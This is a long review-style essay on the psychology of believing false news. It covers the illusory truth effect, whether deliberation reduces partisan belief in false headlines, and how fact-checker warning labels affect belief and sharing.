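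These results contradict the idea that the mind marks only falsehoods. They also count against the conclusion that people cannot adopt a sceptical attitude, because participants who expected falsehood guessed "false" when their memory failed. But Nadarevic and Bell did not interrupt anyone, and they measured memory for a badge, which is not quite the same as belief in the claim. A memory test several minutes later would not detect a belief that lasted only half a second after reading. The Spinozan model could therefore still be right about that first moment, but this would matter little to someone who later decides whether to share a post.

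### A default in favour of belief

A weaker idea, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine calls truth-default theory, can explain why people so often take claims on trust. It doesn't require that understanding a claim include believing it. According to *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* (Levine, 2019), people passively accept what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. This makes cooperation efficient, because most of what people hear is true and checking all of it would take too long, but it also makes people easy to deceive.

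Levine notes the similarity to Gilbert's model, in which disbelief also takes deliberate thought. But circumstances can override a default, so a person who expects lies can start out doubting. Gilbert's second experiment seemed to rule this out, though participants in the mostly false group plainly did it.

In Levine's paper on lie detection, people who watch a speaker and judge whether the person is lying are right about 54% of the time. Levine argues that this is because liars give off few reliable signals, and that the remedy is evidence from outside the conversation, such as fact-checking. A warning label fits this theory well because it both triggers suspicion and supplies outside evidence.

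Truth-default theory may also explain Pfänder and Altay's finding that survey participants lean towards doubting true news. Asking people whether a claim is accurate gives them a reason to be suspicious, so they stop assuming it is true. The theory predicts that people who are only scrolling are less guarded, but researchers cannot easily check this, because asking for any rating will put people on guard.

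The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends the full Spinozan view. *Biased by our imaginings* (Sullivan‐Bissett, 2018) summarises it as the view that people believe any statement that could be true or false as soon as they have it in mind. On this view, someone who reads "dogs are made of paper" believes it for an instant and then revises the belief. It would also explain why some people seem to believe and disbelieve the same thing, since they accepted the claim on reading it and their later rejection did not fully remove the belief. Mandelbaum uses this to argue that implicit biases, the unconscious associations that can affect how someone treats members of a group, are beliefs that people hold without knowing it.

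Sullivan‐Bissett objects that calling something a belief is useful only if it behaves as beliefs normally do. A belief that appears without evidence and vanishes a moment later does not help explain what people do. Sullivan‐Bissett describes an experiment in which participants hesitated to take sugar from a jar marked "not poison", even though they had labeled the jar themselves. A Spinozan could say that they briefly believed the jar held poison, while an opponent could say that they never believed this and merely found the word "poison" unpleasant. The two sides agree on what the participants did but disagree about what "belief" means. Studies of warning labels define belief as how accurate a person rates a claim, and these participants would presumably have rated the claim that the jar held poison as false.

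### What a second reading adds

Even if reading a claim once is not enough to make a person believe it, further readings may make them more likely to. Many people see popular false stories more than once, in different posts and from different friends. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a claim as truer after seeing it before. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of each statement in a second list, half of which they have already seen. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between the average ratings of the repeated and new statements.

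Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants. They estimated that repeating a claim raises its truth rating by g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Here g is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new claims, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for small samples. This makes results from different rating scales comparable. On a six-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, for instance, a g of 0.37 means that repetition raises the average rating by 0.44 points.

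Under the signal detection model, if 30% of people would accept a new false claim and an earlier reading raises its plausibility by 0.37 standard deviations, about 44% would accept it the second time. That is a large change for a single earlier reading, and about the most one could expect. For headlines, as opposed to trivia, Ye and colleagues found an effect of only 0.17, which would raise acceptance from 30% to 36%. The effect may be smaller because researchers choose trivia that could plausibly be true or false, while false headlines are often easier to spot. Social media posts may also put readers on their guard.

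Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that researchers have left disappointing results unpublished. Ye and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the effect that a study with almost no sampling error would find, which gave the figure of 0.37. After allowing for chance, the effects still varied between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect, so some kinds of experiment produce a strong effect and others none.

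The size of the repetition effect is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned a meta-analysis for *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* but abandoned it because too many papers did not report how much the ratings varied. Filling those gaps with values from other studies assumes that ratings vary as much in careless studies as in careful ones, which may inflate the result. Ye and colleagues filled such gaps for 136 of their 366 effect sizes, and the overall effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 whether they used the lowest, middle or highest plausible values. Repetition therefore almost certainly raises ratings of truth, but estimates of small differences between conditions are less reliable.

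### Two explanations of the effect

The older explanation is fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. A sentence is easier to read the second time. Ease is often a reasonable clue to truth, because true claims tend to fit what a person knows and to be repeated. When the ease comes only from having read the sentence before, the reader mistakes it for a sign that the sentence is true. Experiments that vary ease without repetition support this explanation. Antes and colleagues describe one by Reber and Schwarz, who printed statements in black on white or in yellow on white. People judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were. When Unkelbach first taught participants that easy statements tended to be false, the preference reversed.

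Referential theory explains the effect by proposing that readers judge a statement by whether the things it mentions are present and connected in their memory. Reading "Manama is the capital of Bahrain" creates or strengthens a link between Manama and Bahrain. On the second reading the link is already there, so the statement seems to agree with what the reader knows. Udry and Barber found that repeating the same concepts does not make the second statement more believable if it connects them in a way that conflicts with the first. This is hard to explain by ease of reading alone, since the words are still familiar.

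The explanations are compatible, because well-connected memories are also easier to use. Both fit the finding that a paraphrase had at least as much effect as an exact repetition (g = 0.63 and 0.36, a difference that was not statistically significant, with only 16 effect sizes for paraphrases). A false story can therefore gain credibility as people repeat it in different words. Earlier experiments also found the effect in people who knew enough to see that a statement was false, and in people paid for accurate answers. The effect does not hold reliably for extremely implausible statements.

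Neither explanation depends on the Spinozan model. A person can read a claim, form no opinion about it, and later find it plausible because it is familiar. This is consistent with the Cartesian model, in which a reader can understand a claim without marking it true or false. Reading can therefore lead to belief without being enough to cause it.

### What weakens the effect, and how labels alter it

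Ye and colleagues compared experiments that differed in what happened when participants first read a statement. The conditions of that first reading mattered more than those of the later judgement.

| What happened at the first reading | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
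| Participant did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Participant only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| General warning that some statements were false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No general warning | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |
| Sign that this statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| No sign either way | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
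| Sign that this statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |

These are plain averages. Experiments that warned people may have differed in other ways, so Ye and colleagues ran a second analysis that held the other features constant.

The effect nearly disappeared when people judged whether a statement was true as they first read it, and the reduction remained in the second analysis. Judging a claim probably brings relevant knowledge to mind, and people may later recall their verdict instead of relying on familiarity. But the protection seems to fade: in the individual experiments that Ye and colleagues cite, it was strongest when the second reading came soon after the first, and was gone after about two days. Asking people about accuracy could therefore protect them from a story they see again that evening, but probably not from one they see again the following week.

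General warnings made no detectable difference, whether given before the first reading or before the later judgement, but this does not show that they are useless. Ye and colleagues excluded experimental conditions designed to reduce the effect, so the remaining warnings were mostly routine instructions that some statements would be false. For 162 effect sizes, they could not tell whether participants had received any such instruction. Many participants in the pooled studies were judging truth anyway, so a warning would have added little for them. When Jalbert and colleagues tested warnings directly, a warning before the first reading did reduce the effect.

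Marking a particular statement as false had the largest effect. Repeated statements marked this way seemed less true than new ones. In the *Peer Review File* published with the article, one reviewer asked for this to be made clear, because a revised draft said the effect of repetition had shrunk when the figures showed it had reversed. Marking a statement as true seemed to strengthen the effect of repetition, though this result did not hold under every method of filling in the missing data.

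Warning labels are only one kind of "sign", however. Some experiments told participants that everything a certain speaker said was false. Others began the statement with words such as "it is unlikely that", or revealed the answer after the participant had read it. When Ye and colleagues separated the signs that a claim was false by type, the figure was −0.73 for unreliable sources, −0.57 for doubtful phrasing, −0.91 for answers given immediately and −1.12 for answers given later. For labels it was 0.04, from only five effect sizes.

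The article does not make clear what that 0.04 measures. It could be the effect of repetition on labelled statements, which would mean labels cancelled that effect, or the difference between labelled and unmarked statements, which would mean labels did nothing. The second reading is likelier, because the five types average about −0.68 when weighted by their number of effect sizes. That is close to the overall difference between false signs and no sign (−0.66) and far from the overall effect for false signs (−0.18). Either way, the uncertainty is wide, and five results are too few to show whether labels work against repetition.

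The label's wording may explain part of this. In earlier experiments that Ye and colleagues summarise, a notice that outside fact-checkers disputed a claim did little to stop repetition from increasing belief in it, while a plain "false" label removed that effect. They did not compare the two wordings in their own analysis. "Disputed" means that people disagree about a claim, which is also true of many accurate claims.

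A mark also helps at the second reading only if people remember it. Participants in the advertising experiment were told to memorise what they saw and were tested within about 20 minutes, yet they remembered a "false" badge only about 60% of the time for claims they recognised. Someone scrolling through a feed will remember far fewer. People who forget the mark but still find the claim familiar have only that familiarity to judge it by. Ye and colleagues note that source reliability signs may likewise help only if people recall them when they judge the claim.

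The review covers only experiments in which no mark was visible at the second reading. Its results therefore apply when somebody sees a labelled post and later meets the same claim without its label, in a screenshot or in a friend's own words. It also covers only one earlier reading, whereas people may see a popular falsehood many times. Repetition had about the same effect on participants who had five seconds or less to answer as on those who answered in their own time (0.42 and 0.37). On this evidence, more time to think did not undo the effect of familiarity.

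## What thinking longer does to belief in false news

Time to think did little to counter the effect of familiarity in the experiments on repeated claims, but it may still help people judge headlines that are new to them. Researchers usually study this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, nearly effortless intuitive judgement from deliberate judgement, which takes time and attention. They disagree about how deliberation affects people's judgements of political news.

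On the classical account, thinking longer corrects intuitive mistakes. A false headline appeals at first because it is shocking or stirs strong feelings, but a reader who stops to think notices that it is unlikely to be true.

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School developed the motivated account, in which people use deliberate judgement to defend the beliefs of their political side. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a person whose opinion seems disloyal to friends and colleagues can lose their trust, or even work. Individuals therefore have an incentive to reach the conclusion their group favours, and those who reason well can find better grounds for it. On this account, more thought should push the two sides further apart.

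| Headline | Belief after more thought, classical account | Belief after more thought, motivated account |
|---|---|---|
| False, suits the reader's side | Falls | Rises |
| False, suits the other side | Falls | Falls |
| True, suits the reader's side | Does not fall | Rises |
| True, suits the other side | Does not fall | Falls |

The accounts conflict most sharply over false headlines that suit the reader's side and true ones that suit the other side.

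### Partisans who are good with numbers

The best-known evidence for the motivated account is *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). In 2013, the researchers gave 1,111 American adults word problems to measure numeracy, which is skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully. Each person then saw a table of results from an invented study, which tested either whether a skin cream cleared up rashes or whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The numbers were always the same, but the researchers randomly swapped the column headings, so that the cream or the ban worked in some tables and backfired in others.

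*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of a table designed to mislead anyone who only glances at it. Among cities that controlled guns, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities that did not, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in 75% of them (223 of 298) and in 84% of the others (107 of 128). But gun control seems to increase crime if you compare only 223 with 107.

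Across all versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered correctly when the table was about skin cream, but only 57% did when it was about guns. Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely people were to answer correctly when the correct answer favoured their side. The gap was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy. The difference between these two gaps, 20 points, had a margin of error of 16.

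Kahan and colleagues argue that numerate people tend to do the full calculation only when they dislike the answer a quick look suggests. A numerate conservative who glances at the example above sees that gun control seems to fail, likes that result and stops there. A numerate liberal dislikes it, looks for a mistake and finds one. Less numerate people on either side are less able to find the mistake, so their conclusions end up closer together.

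Later researchers have mostly failed to find the same pattern. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list ten earlier attempts by other teams, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that some attempts failed because their samples did not represent the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 people, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They also tested four political topics besides gun control.

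People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, so politics affected their reasoning. But numeracy helped them equally whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control alone, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. That is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, although the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

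The difficulty of a problem may explain much of the partisan error in people's answers. In two experiments, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, 2025) asked participants to interpret a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism, first without help and then with it. Written instructions for the calculation only slightly reduced the errors that suited people's ideology, while adding the percentages to the table reduced them substantially. Seeing the problem twice cannot explain that substantial reduction, because participants in both experiments saw it twice. People seem to rely on what they already believe when working out the answer takes too much effort.

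Interpreting a table of crime figures is also a poor test of how people judge headlines, which requires no arithmetic. Numerate people differ from others in what they know and believe as well as in how much they think, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of thinking.

### Answering the same headline twice

To isolate the effect of thinking longer, researchers have to change how much the same people think. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had participants judge each headline twice. Participants first memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. This took up working memory, the capacity for holding and using information in the moment, on which deliberate judgement depends. They then saw a headline and had seven seconds to say whether it accurately described something that had happened. Seven seconds was the average time people in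 an earlier test had needed to read a headline. Afterwards, participants saw the same headline again, without dots or a deadline, and gave a second answer.

The main study had 1,012 American participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judged 16 headlines that had circulated on social media, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Republicans and Democrats. The researchers planned for about 600 people to answer twice and 400 to answer once with no time limit. The second group served as a comparison because being asked twice might itself affect people's answers, for example by hinting that their first answer was wrong or by tempting them to stand by it.

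In a pre-test with politically neutral headlines, 623 people distinguished true from false better in their second answers than in their first. The same happened with political headlines. After thinking, people believed false headlines less, while their belief in true ones hardly changed. This held whether or not a headline suited their political side.

### What the coefficients mean

Bago and colleagues report their results as coefficients from a logistic regression, a model that predicts the odds of a "yes". Odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, so a 40% chance is odds of 0.67. Each coefficient is added to the logarithm of the odds. Leaving out the terms that allow for differences between individual people and headlines, the model is

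log odds of "accurate" = constant + 1.56T − 0.38R − 0.21D + 0.36TR + 0.004DR − 0.30TD + 0.03TRD

T is 1 for a true headline and 0 for a false one, R is 1 for the second answer and 0 for the first, and D is 1 if the headline goes against the participant's politics and 0 if it suits them. This coding is inferred from how the researchers describe their results, and the results fit it closely.

For a false headline that suits the reader, only the −0.38 applies between the first answer and the second, so the odds of believing it are multiplied by e^−0.38, or 0.68. For a true headline, the 0.36 almost cancels the −0.38, so the odds are multiplied by e^−0.02, or 0.98, which is practically no change. The 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52) therefore measures how much thinking longer separates true headlines from false ones.

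Percentages are easier to picture, but they depend on a starting point. Suppose that readers accept a false headline that suits their side in 40% of first answers. This figure is invented, and the other percentages are calculated from it using the model.

| Headline | Accepted at first answer | Accepted at second answer |
|---|---|---|
| False, suits the reader's side | 40% | 31% |
| False, suits the other side | 35% | 27% |
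| True, suits the reader's side | 76% | 76% |
| True, suits the other side | 66% | 66% |

Thinking longer lowers belief in false headlines by eight or nine points. Discernment rises from 36 to 44 points for headlines that fit the reader's politics, and by about as much for headlines that don't. The gap between the two political sides barely changes.

The motivated account predicts that thinking longer will widen this partisan gap, and the coefficient of 0.004 tests that prediction. The estimate is close to zero but not perfectly precise, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.17. At the lower end of the interval, people's second answers would show them accepting 31% of false headlines that suit their politics and 24% of those that do not, a gap of seven points instead of four. The study could therefore have missed a small partisan effect of thinking, but not one as large as Kahan reported among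 numerate people.

The comparison group also provides evidence against the motivated account. People who answered once, with unlimited time, were more likely to believe true headlines that favored the other political side than people who answered under time pressure. Kahan's theory predicts that they would use the extra time to find reasons to reject those headlines. Bago and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

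People also tended to keep their first answers. For neutral headlines and those that suited the other side, people who had already given a quick answer were worse at telling true from false on their second attempt than a comparison group who answered only once. The 0.36 may therefore understate how much thinking helps someone who has not yet committed to an opinion.

### How much the first answer already gets right

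In the same model, people distinguished true from false headlines quite well within seven seconds. At the first answer, the odds of accepting a true headline that suited the reader were 4.8 times the odds of accepting a false one (e^1.56). At the second answer, they were 6.8 times as high. On the model's logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the final separation was already present at the first answer. Seven seconds is much too long to test whether people accept a claim automatically as they read it, but it is longer than many people spend on a headline in a feed.

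Readers' politics also affected their answers from the start. When a headline went against a reader's politics, the odds that they accepted it were about 19% lower if it was false and 40% lower if it was true. These effects were the same in both answers, so thinking longer neither caused this bias nor removed it.

The results may not apply widely, because the participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who do not represent the American public. Bago and colleagues reply that they were comparing headlines that suited people's politics with headlines that did not, rather than Republicans with Democrats. More seriously, as they acknowledge, belief in the false headlines was low, so the sample may not have included the people most easily taken in. The experiment also tested only the effect of preventing people from thinking as they normally would in a survey, so it does not show that urging them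 to think harder than normal would help them further.

### Time pressure alone, and news on a phone

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development tested a time limit without the dots in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. They showed 760 Americans 16 true and 16 false headlines and paid them five pence for each correct answer. Half had to answer within six seconds. They were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those with no limit. Since there were equal numbers of true and false headlines, discernment is twice the accuracy minus 100, or about 39 points with the time limit and 45 without it.

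The six-point difference is similar to the one in the table above, but here people under time pressure made more mistakes about true headlines as well as false ones. Using signal detection theory, Sultan and colleagues found that people had become worse at telling true from false but no more inclined to answer "true". The dots might explain why this result differs from the earlier one, or the headlines might, since Sultan and colleagues had removed those that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong.

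*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) reports a more natural test, run on people's own phones. For two weeks, 110 students at the University of Konstanz received three news items a day, each as soon as the BBC or the German broadcaster Tagesschau had published it. They saw the original text, a language model's faithful paraphrase or a version with false information inserted by the model, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. On a random half of occasions, the text disappeared after seven seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer.

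With unlimited time, readers rated false items about 1.1 points lower than true ones. The time limit narrowed this gap by about a quarter. It raised ratings of false items by 0.22 points and had no significant effect on true ones. The false items in this experiment were new, while most headline experiments use old ones that have already been debunked, so this is better evidence about what people see in a feed.

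It is less clear that thinking made the difference. Participants without the limit could reread the text, which stayed on the screen beside the questions, while those with the limit had to rely on memory. Nearly nine in ten participants were women, and all were students. The researchers told them after each item whether it was true, and this feedback, along with two weeks of rating accuracy, may have made them unusually careful.

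### People who tend to reflect

Other researchers compare people who tend to reflect with people who do not. They usually measure this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? Many people think of first, but the answer is second.

Pennycook and Rand had found that people who score well on the test are less likely to believe false news, even when it suits their politics. A defender of the motivated account can object that invented stories are too implausible for clever people to talk themselves into. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which give a slanted account of real events. One example was a headline that Donald Trump "Says Stupid Things On Fox" and that prosecutors had used them in court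 within two hours. The event was real, but the headline left out what Trump had said.

The study had 1,973 American participants. About half judged the accuracy of each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. One sample came from Mechanical Turk and the other from Lucid, a survey company that matched its participants to the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. The table shows how strongly test scores correlated with belief in false and true headlines. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and a negative one means that more reflective people believed the headlines less.

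| Sample and preferred candidate in 2016 | False, own side | True, own side | True, other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, Clinton | −0.36 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Mechanical Turk, Trump | −0.35 | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| Lucid, Clinton | −0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Lucid, Trump | −0.11 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

In all four groups, more reflective people believed false headlines from their own side less, although the correlation in the last group was not statistically significant. The motivated account predicts the opposite. But more reflective Trump supporters on Mechanical Turk were more likely to believe true headlines that suited them and less likely to believe true headlines that did not, as Kahan would expect. More reflective Clinton supporters showed no such pattern, and they were not significantly less likely than other Clinton supporters to believe hyperpartisan headlines from their own side.

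Ross and colleagues suggest that their choice of headlines may have produced the difference between the parties, or that reflective conservatives may be more prone to motivated reasoning. They add that some of the reflective Trump supporters may have been libertarians, who tend to do well on the test and differ from other Republicans on social issues.

The correlations between test scores and discernment were weaker in the Lucid sample, which resembled the public more closely. They were as high as 0.42 on Mechanical Turk and as low as 0.15 on Lucid, so scores accounted for between 2% and 18% of the differences in discernment. The general link still seems secure. According to *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, meta-analytic work has shown a robust association between analytic thinking and the ability to tell true from false. The evidence is less consistent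 for need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thought.

Reflective people have part of their advantage almost at once, so this link does not show that they do better because they think longer about each headline. In the two-response experiment, people with high scores were already better at the first answer, though their advantage grew at the second. In the experiment by Sultan and colleagues, the advantage was about as large under a six-second limit as without one. Reflective people may know more or have learned which stories tend to be false.

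Research on reasoning in general suggests the same. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the common assumption that intuition produces one kind of answer and deliberation another. Beucler (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested this assumption with the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", without noticing that it was Noah. The usual explanation is that people who are fooled don't sense their mistake, and that others avoid it only by deliberately correcting their first thought. Beucler concluded from three experiments with the two-response method that this explanation needs revising.

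Sultan and colleagues also found some support for a weaker version of Kahan's claim. Among participants with unlimited time, more reflective people were somewhat more inclined to call a headline true if it suited their side and false if it did not. They did not detect this tendency under time pressure, which fits the idea that people need time to defend their side, but the difference between the two conditions could have been due to chance. More reflective people were still better overall at telling true headlines from false ones.

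### Asking people to explain

If having less time to think does harm, a platform might try getting people to think for longer. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tested one way to do this with 501 Americans. Participants first rated how interesting they found 12 headlines. They then saw those 12 again, mixed with 12 new ones, and rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share each. Before answering, about half had to write how they knew the headline was true or false.

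Writing an explanation lowered people's average willingness to share false headlines from 2.11 to 1.79 and left their willingness to share true ones almost unchanged (2.17 and 2.20). The comparison group was about as willing to share false headlines as true ones, so nearly all of the gap between the two in the explanation group came from writing explanations. The percentage of people willing to share at least one false headline fell from 57% to 39%.

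The effect was weaker for headlines participants had already seen. The intention fell by 0.42 points for new false headlines and by 0.22 for repeated ones. Fazio suggests that the repeated headlines seemed truer, so people found them harder to argue against. If so, a prompt to explain works best when someone first sees a story, and a single earlier glance removes about half of the benefit.

Fazio did not measure belief, so the experiment cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Trying to explain may have reminded people of facts that contradicted the headline, slowed them down, or signalled that they ought to share only accurate stories. The last would make the explanation a demanding form of accuracy prompt. Fazio recognises that the design cannot separate these causes. Users also seem unlikely to write a justification for every post they share. Some would presumably share less to avoid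 the trouble, although the unchanged ratings for true headlines suggest that few participants did so.

### Thinking with mistaken beliefs

People can correct a mistake by thinking only if they know something that contradicts it. Most readers know enough to find a blatantly false headline implausible, but fewer can judge a technical argument. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) extended their method to such arguments in *Reasoning about climate change*. Americans recruited through Lucid rated how far they agreed with six arguments, three supporting the view that humans are warming the planet and three opposing it. Some participants had 28 seconds to read each argument while remembering a dot pattern, and the others had no constraints.

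The researchers also asked participants what they already believed about climate change, because party membership is only a rough guide to this. In a survey they cite, 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming to at least some degree. If thinking moved people towards the scientific consensus, everyone would agree more with the arguments supporting it. If people instead reasoned out of political loyalty, thinking would move Republicans and Democrats apart even when they had started with the same beliefs about the climate.

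Neither happened. Thinking brought people's ratings closer to their own earlier beliefs, and it did not increase the effect of party once the researchers accounted for those beliefs. Given time to think, a Republican who accepted the science would therefore find the supporting arguments more convincing, while a Democrat who rejected it would find them less convincing.

This can be sound reasoning about whom to trust, even when it looks like stubbornness. Suppose two people hear the same claim from an unfamiliar source. Each thinks there is an even chance that the source is perfectly reliable, and otherwise assumes that it makes claims at random, with equal chances of being right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, after hearing the claim, each should put the probability that the source is reliable at p/(p + 0.5), where p is how probable they thought the claim was beforehand. Someone who thought the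 claim 90% likely should now think there is a 64% chance that the source is reliable, while someone who thought it 10% likely should put that chance at 17%. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, and they end up disagreeing about the source as well as the claim.

The climate experiment does not rule out motivated reasoning, because honest reasoning and political motives can produce the same pattern. People may have acquired their earlier beliefs through party loyalty. But the experiment does undermine the idea that thinking about new evidence adds further partisan distortion.

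Prior beliefs also seem to affect how people judge health claims. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, belief in pseudoscience was the most important influence on how well people told true from false, although the effects were modest. The paper also describes work by Nahon and colleagues, who found that a bias against COVID-19 vaccines predicted susceptibility to false claims about the vaccines better than the ability to tell true from false did. A reader with such a bias who thinks longer about a false vaccine story may find more reasons to believe it, because they are judging it against mistaken beliefs.

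## What warning labels do to belief

Thinking longer does not help readers whose mistaken beliefs make a false story look plausible. They can learn from a warning label that someone else has checked the claim and found it false. The label can change what they believe only if several steps all succeed.

### From a fact-check to a reader

Fact-checkers have to check a claim before it can be labeled false. Inventing a story is much easier than debunking one, as Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Implied Truth Effect*, so most false stories are never checked. Fact-checkers also tend to reserve the verdict "false" for blatant fabrications, so a slanted account of a real event, or a conspiracy theory assembled from true facts, will usually go without a label.

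The platform then has to match the verdict to posts. The same claim may circulate as a link, a screenshot and a paraphrase, and people who see one version won't see a label attached to another. Labels also take time to attach, and people who see a post before then see no warning. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email, according to which Facebook took over three days to label a story after fact-checkers disputed it.

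Next, the reader has to notice the label. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed participants simulated posts and afterwards asked whether they had seen any warnings. About 90% of those shown warnings said yes, but on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. These participants were rating every post in a survey, so people scrolling through a feed would probably notice fewer warnings.

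Finally, the reader weighs the label against everything else that makes the claim seem likely or unlikely. In Horne's experiment, labels reduced trust in all the posts, but the posts people trusted most without labels were still the ones they trusted most with labels. Readers may also ignore a label because they distrust whoever issued it.

Most experiments test only the last two steps. Researchers pick headlines that fact-checkers have already debunked, label them immediately and show them to participants who are paid to look at them. The results therefore show the effect of a label once the checking and matching have succeeded.

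### The average effect

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, all in the United States. Ten measured belief and 11 measured sharing intention, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research summary, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Participants saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. A randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' labels on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no labels. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, both in relative terms.

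The experiments labelled a high proportion of the false headlines, which a platform would struggle to do. If a platform labelled one false post in ten, and the labels worked as well as in these experiments, belief in false posts would fall by about 2.8% on average (a tenth of 27.6%). This assumes that the labels don't affect belief in the unlabelled posts, which is doubtful.

Martel and Rand also measured trust in fact-checkers with eight questions, such as how often fact-checkers can be trusted to check the news fairly. Among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9% and willingness to share them by 16.7%. If 30% of people would believe a false headline without a label, the label would lower that by about four percentage points in this group, compared with eight for the average participant.

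The smaller figure may be more relevant for platforms. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites evidence that a fairly small group sees most of the false news online. In the United States, conservatives share more of it than liberals do and also trust fact-checkers less. Labels would then have the least effect on the people who need them most. In an earlier analysis, a thesis chapter titled *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel found that trust in fact-checkers influenced how much labels reduced belief, but found no evidence that it influenced how much they reduced sharing.

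Some individual experiments have found no effect. Zhang tested two kinds of Twitter label on false posts about immigration, and neither directly reduced the posts' credibility or people's intention to share them. In an earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) concluded that labels work on average, but that the size of the effect depends on how a platform implements them and what content they are attached to.

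### Whether labels backfire

Researchers once feared that labels would make some people believe false claims more strongly. The fear came largely from an experiment Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010, in which strong conservatives became more likely to believe George W. Bush's false statements about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after reading a correction. Kahan's motivated account would explain this, because a partisan who sees a fact-checker reject a welcome story may think up reasons the fact-checker is wrong.

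Most later experiments have not found this. Pennycook and colleagues tested labels on political headlines and found that they reduced belief in false headlines about twice as much when the headline suited the reader's politics as when it did not. Belief in the headlines that suited readers started higher (25.3%, falling to 21.0%), which left more room for it to drop, but if motivated reasoning were at work, it should have dropped less or even risen. Republicans and Democrats responded alike.

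According to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), Martel and Rand found no backfire even where it seemed most likely, among the participants who were furthest to the right or trusted fact-checkers least. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review of the wider literature on corrections, is more cautious. It notes that several early studies documented backfire on particular issues and advises designers to keep the possibility in mind, but acknowledges that recent work has cast doubt on whether backfire is real.

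Surprisingly, people respond to labels from fact-checkers they say they distrust. Martel and Rand suggest that these people may accept a verdict on one headline but still think fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly. The label may also prompt them to read the headline more carefully and notice its flaws. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly because party leaders do, without holding that opinion firmly. The experiments did not distinguish between these explanations.

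### "Disputed" or "false"

Facebook began marking debunked stories as "Disputed" in December 2016 and dropped the label about a year later. In May 2017, Clayton, Blair and colleagues compared that wording with a blunter one in a study of 2,994 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk (*Real Solutions for Fake News?*, 2021). Most participants saw nine political headlines, six of them false. In some groups, four of the six carried a label citing two fact-checking sites, either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact".

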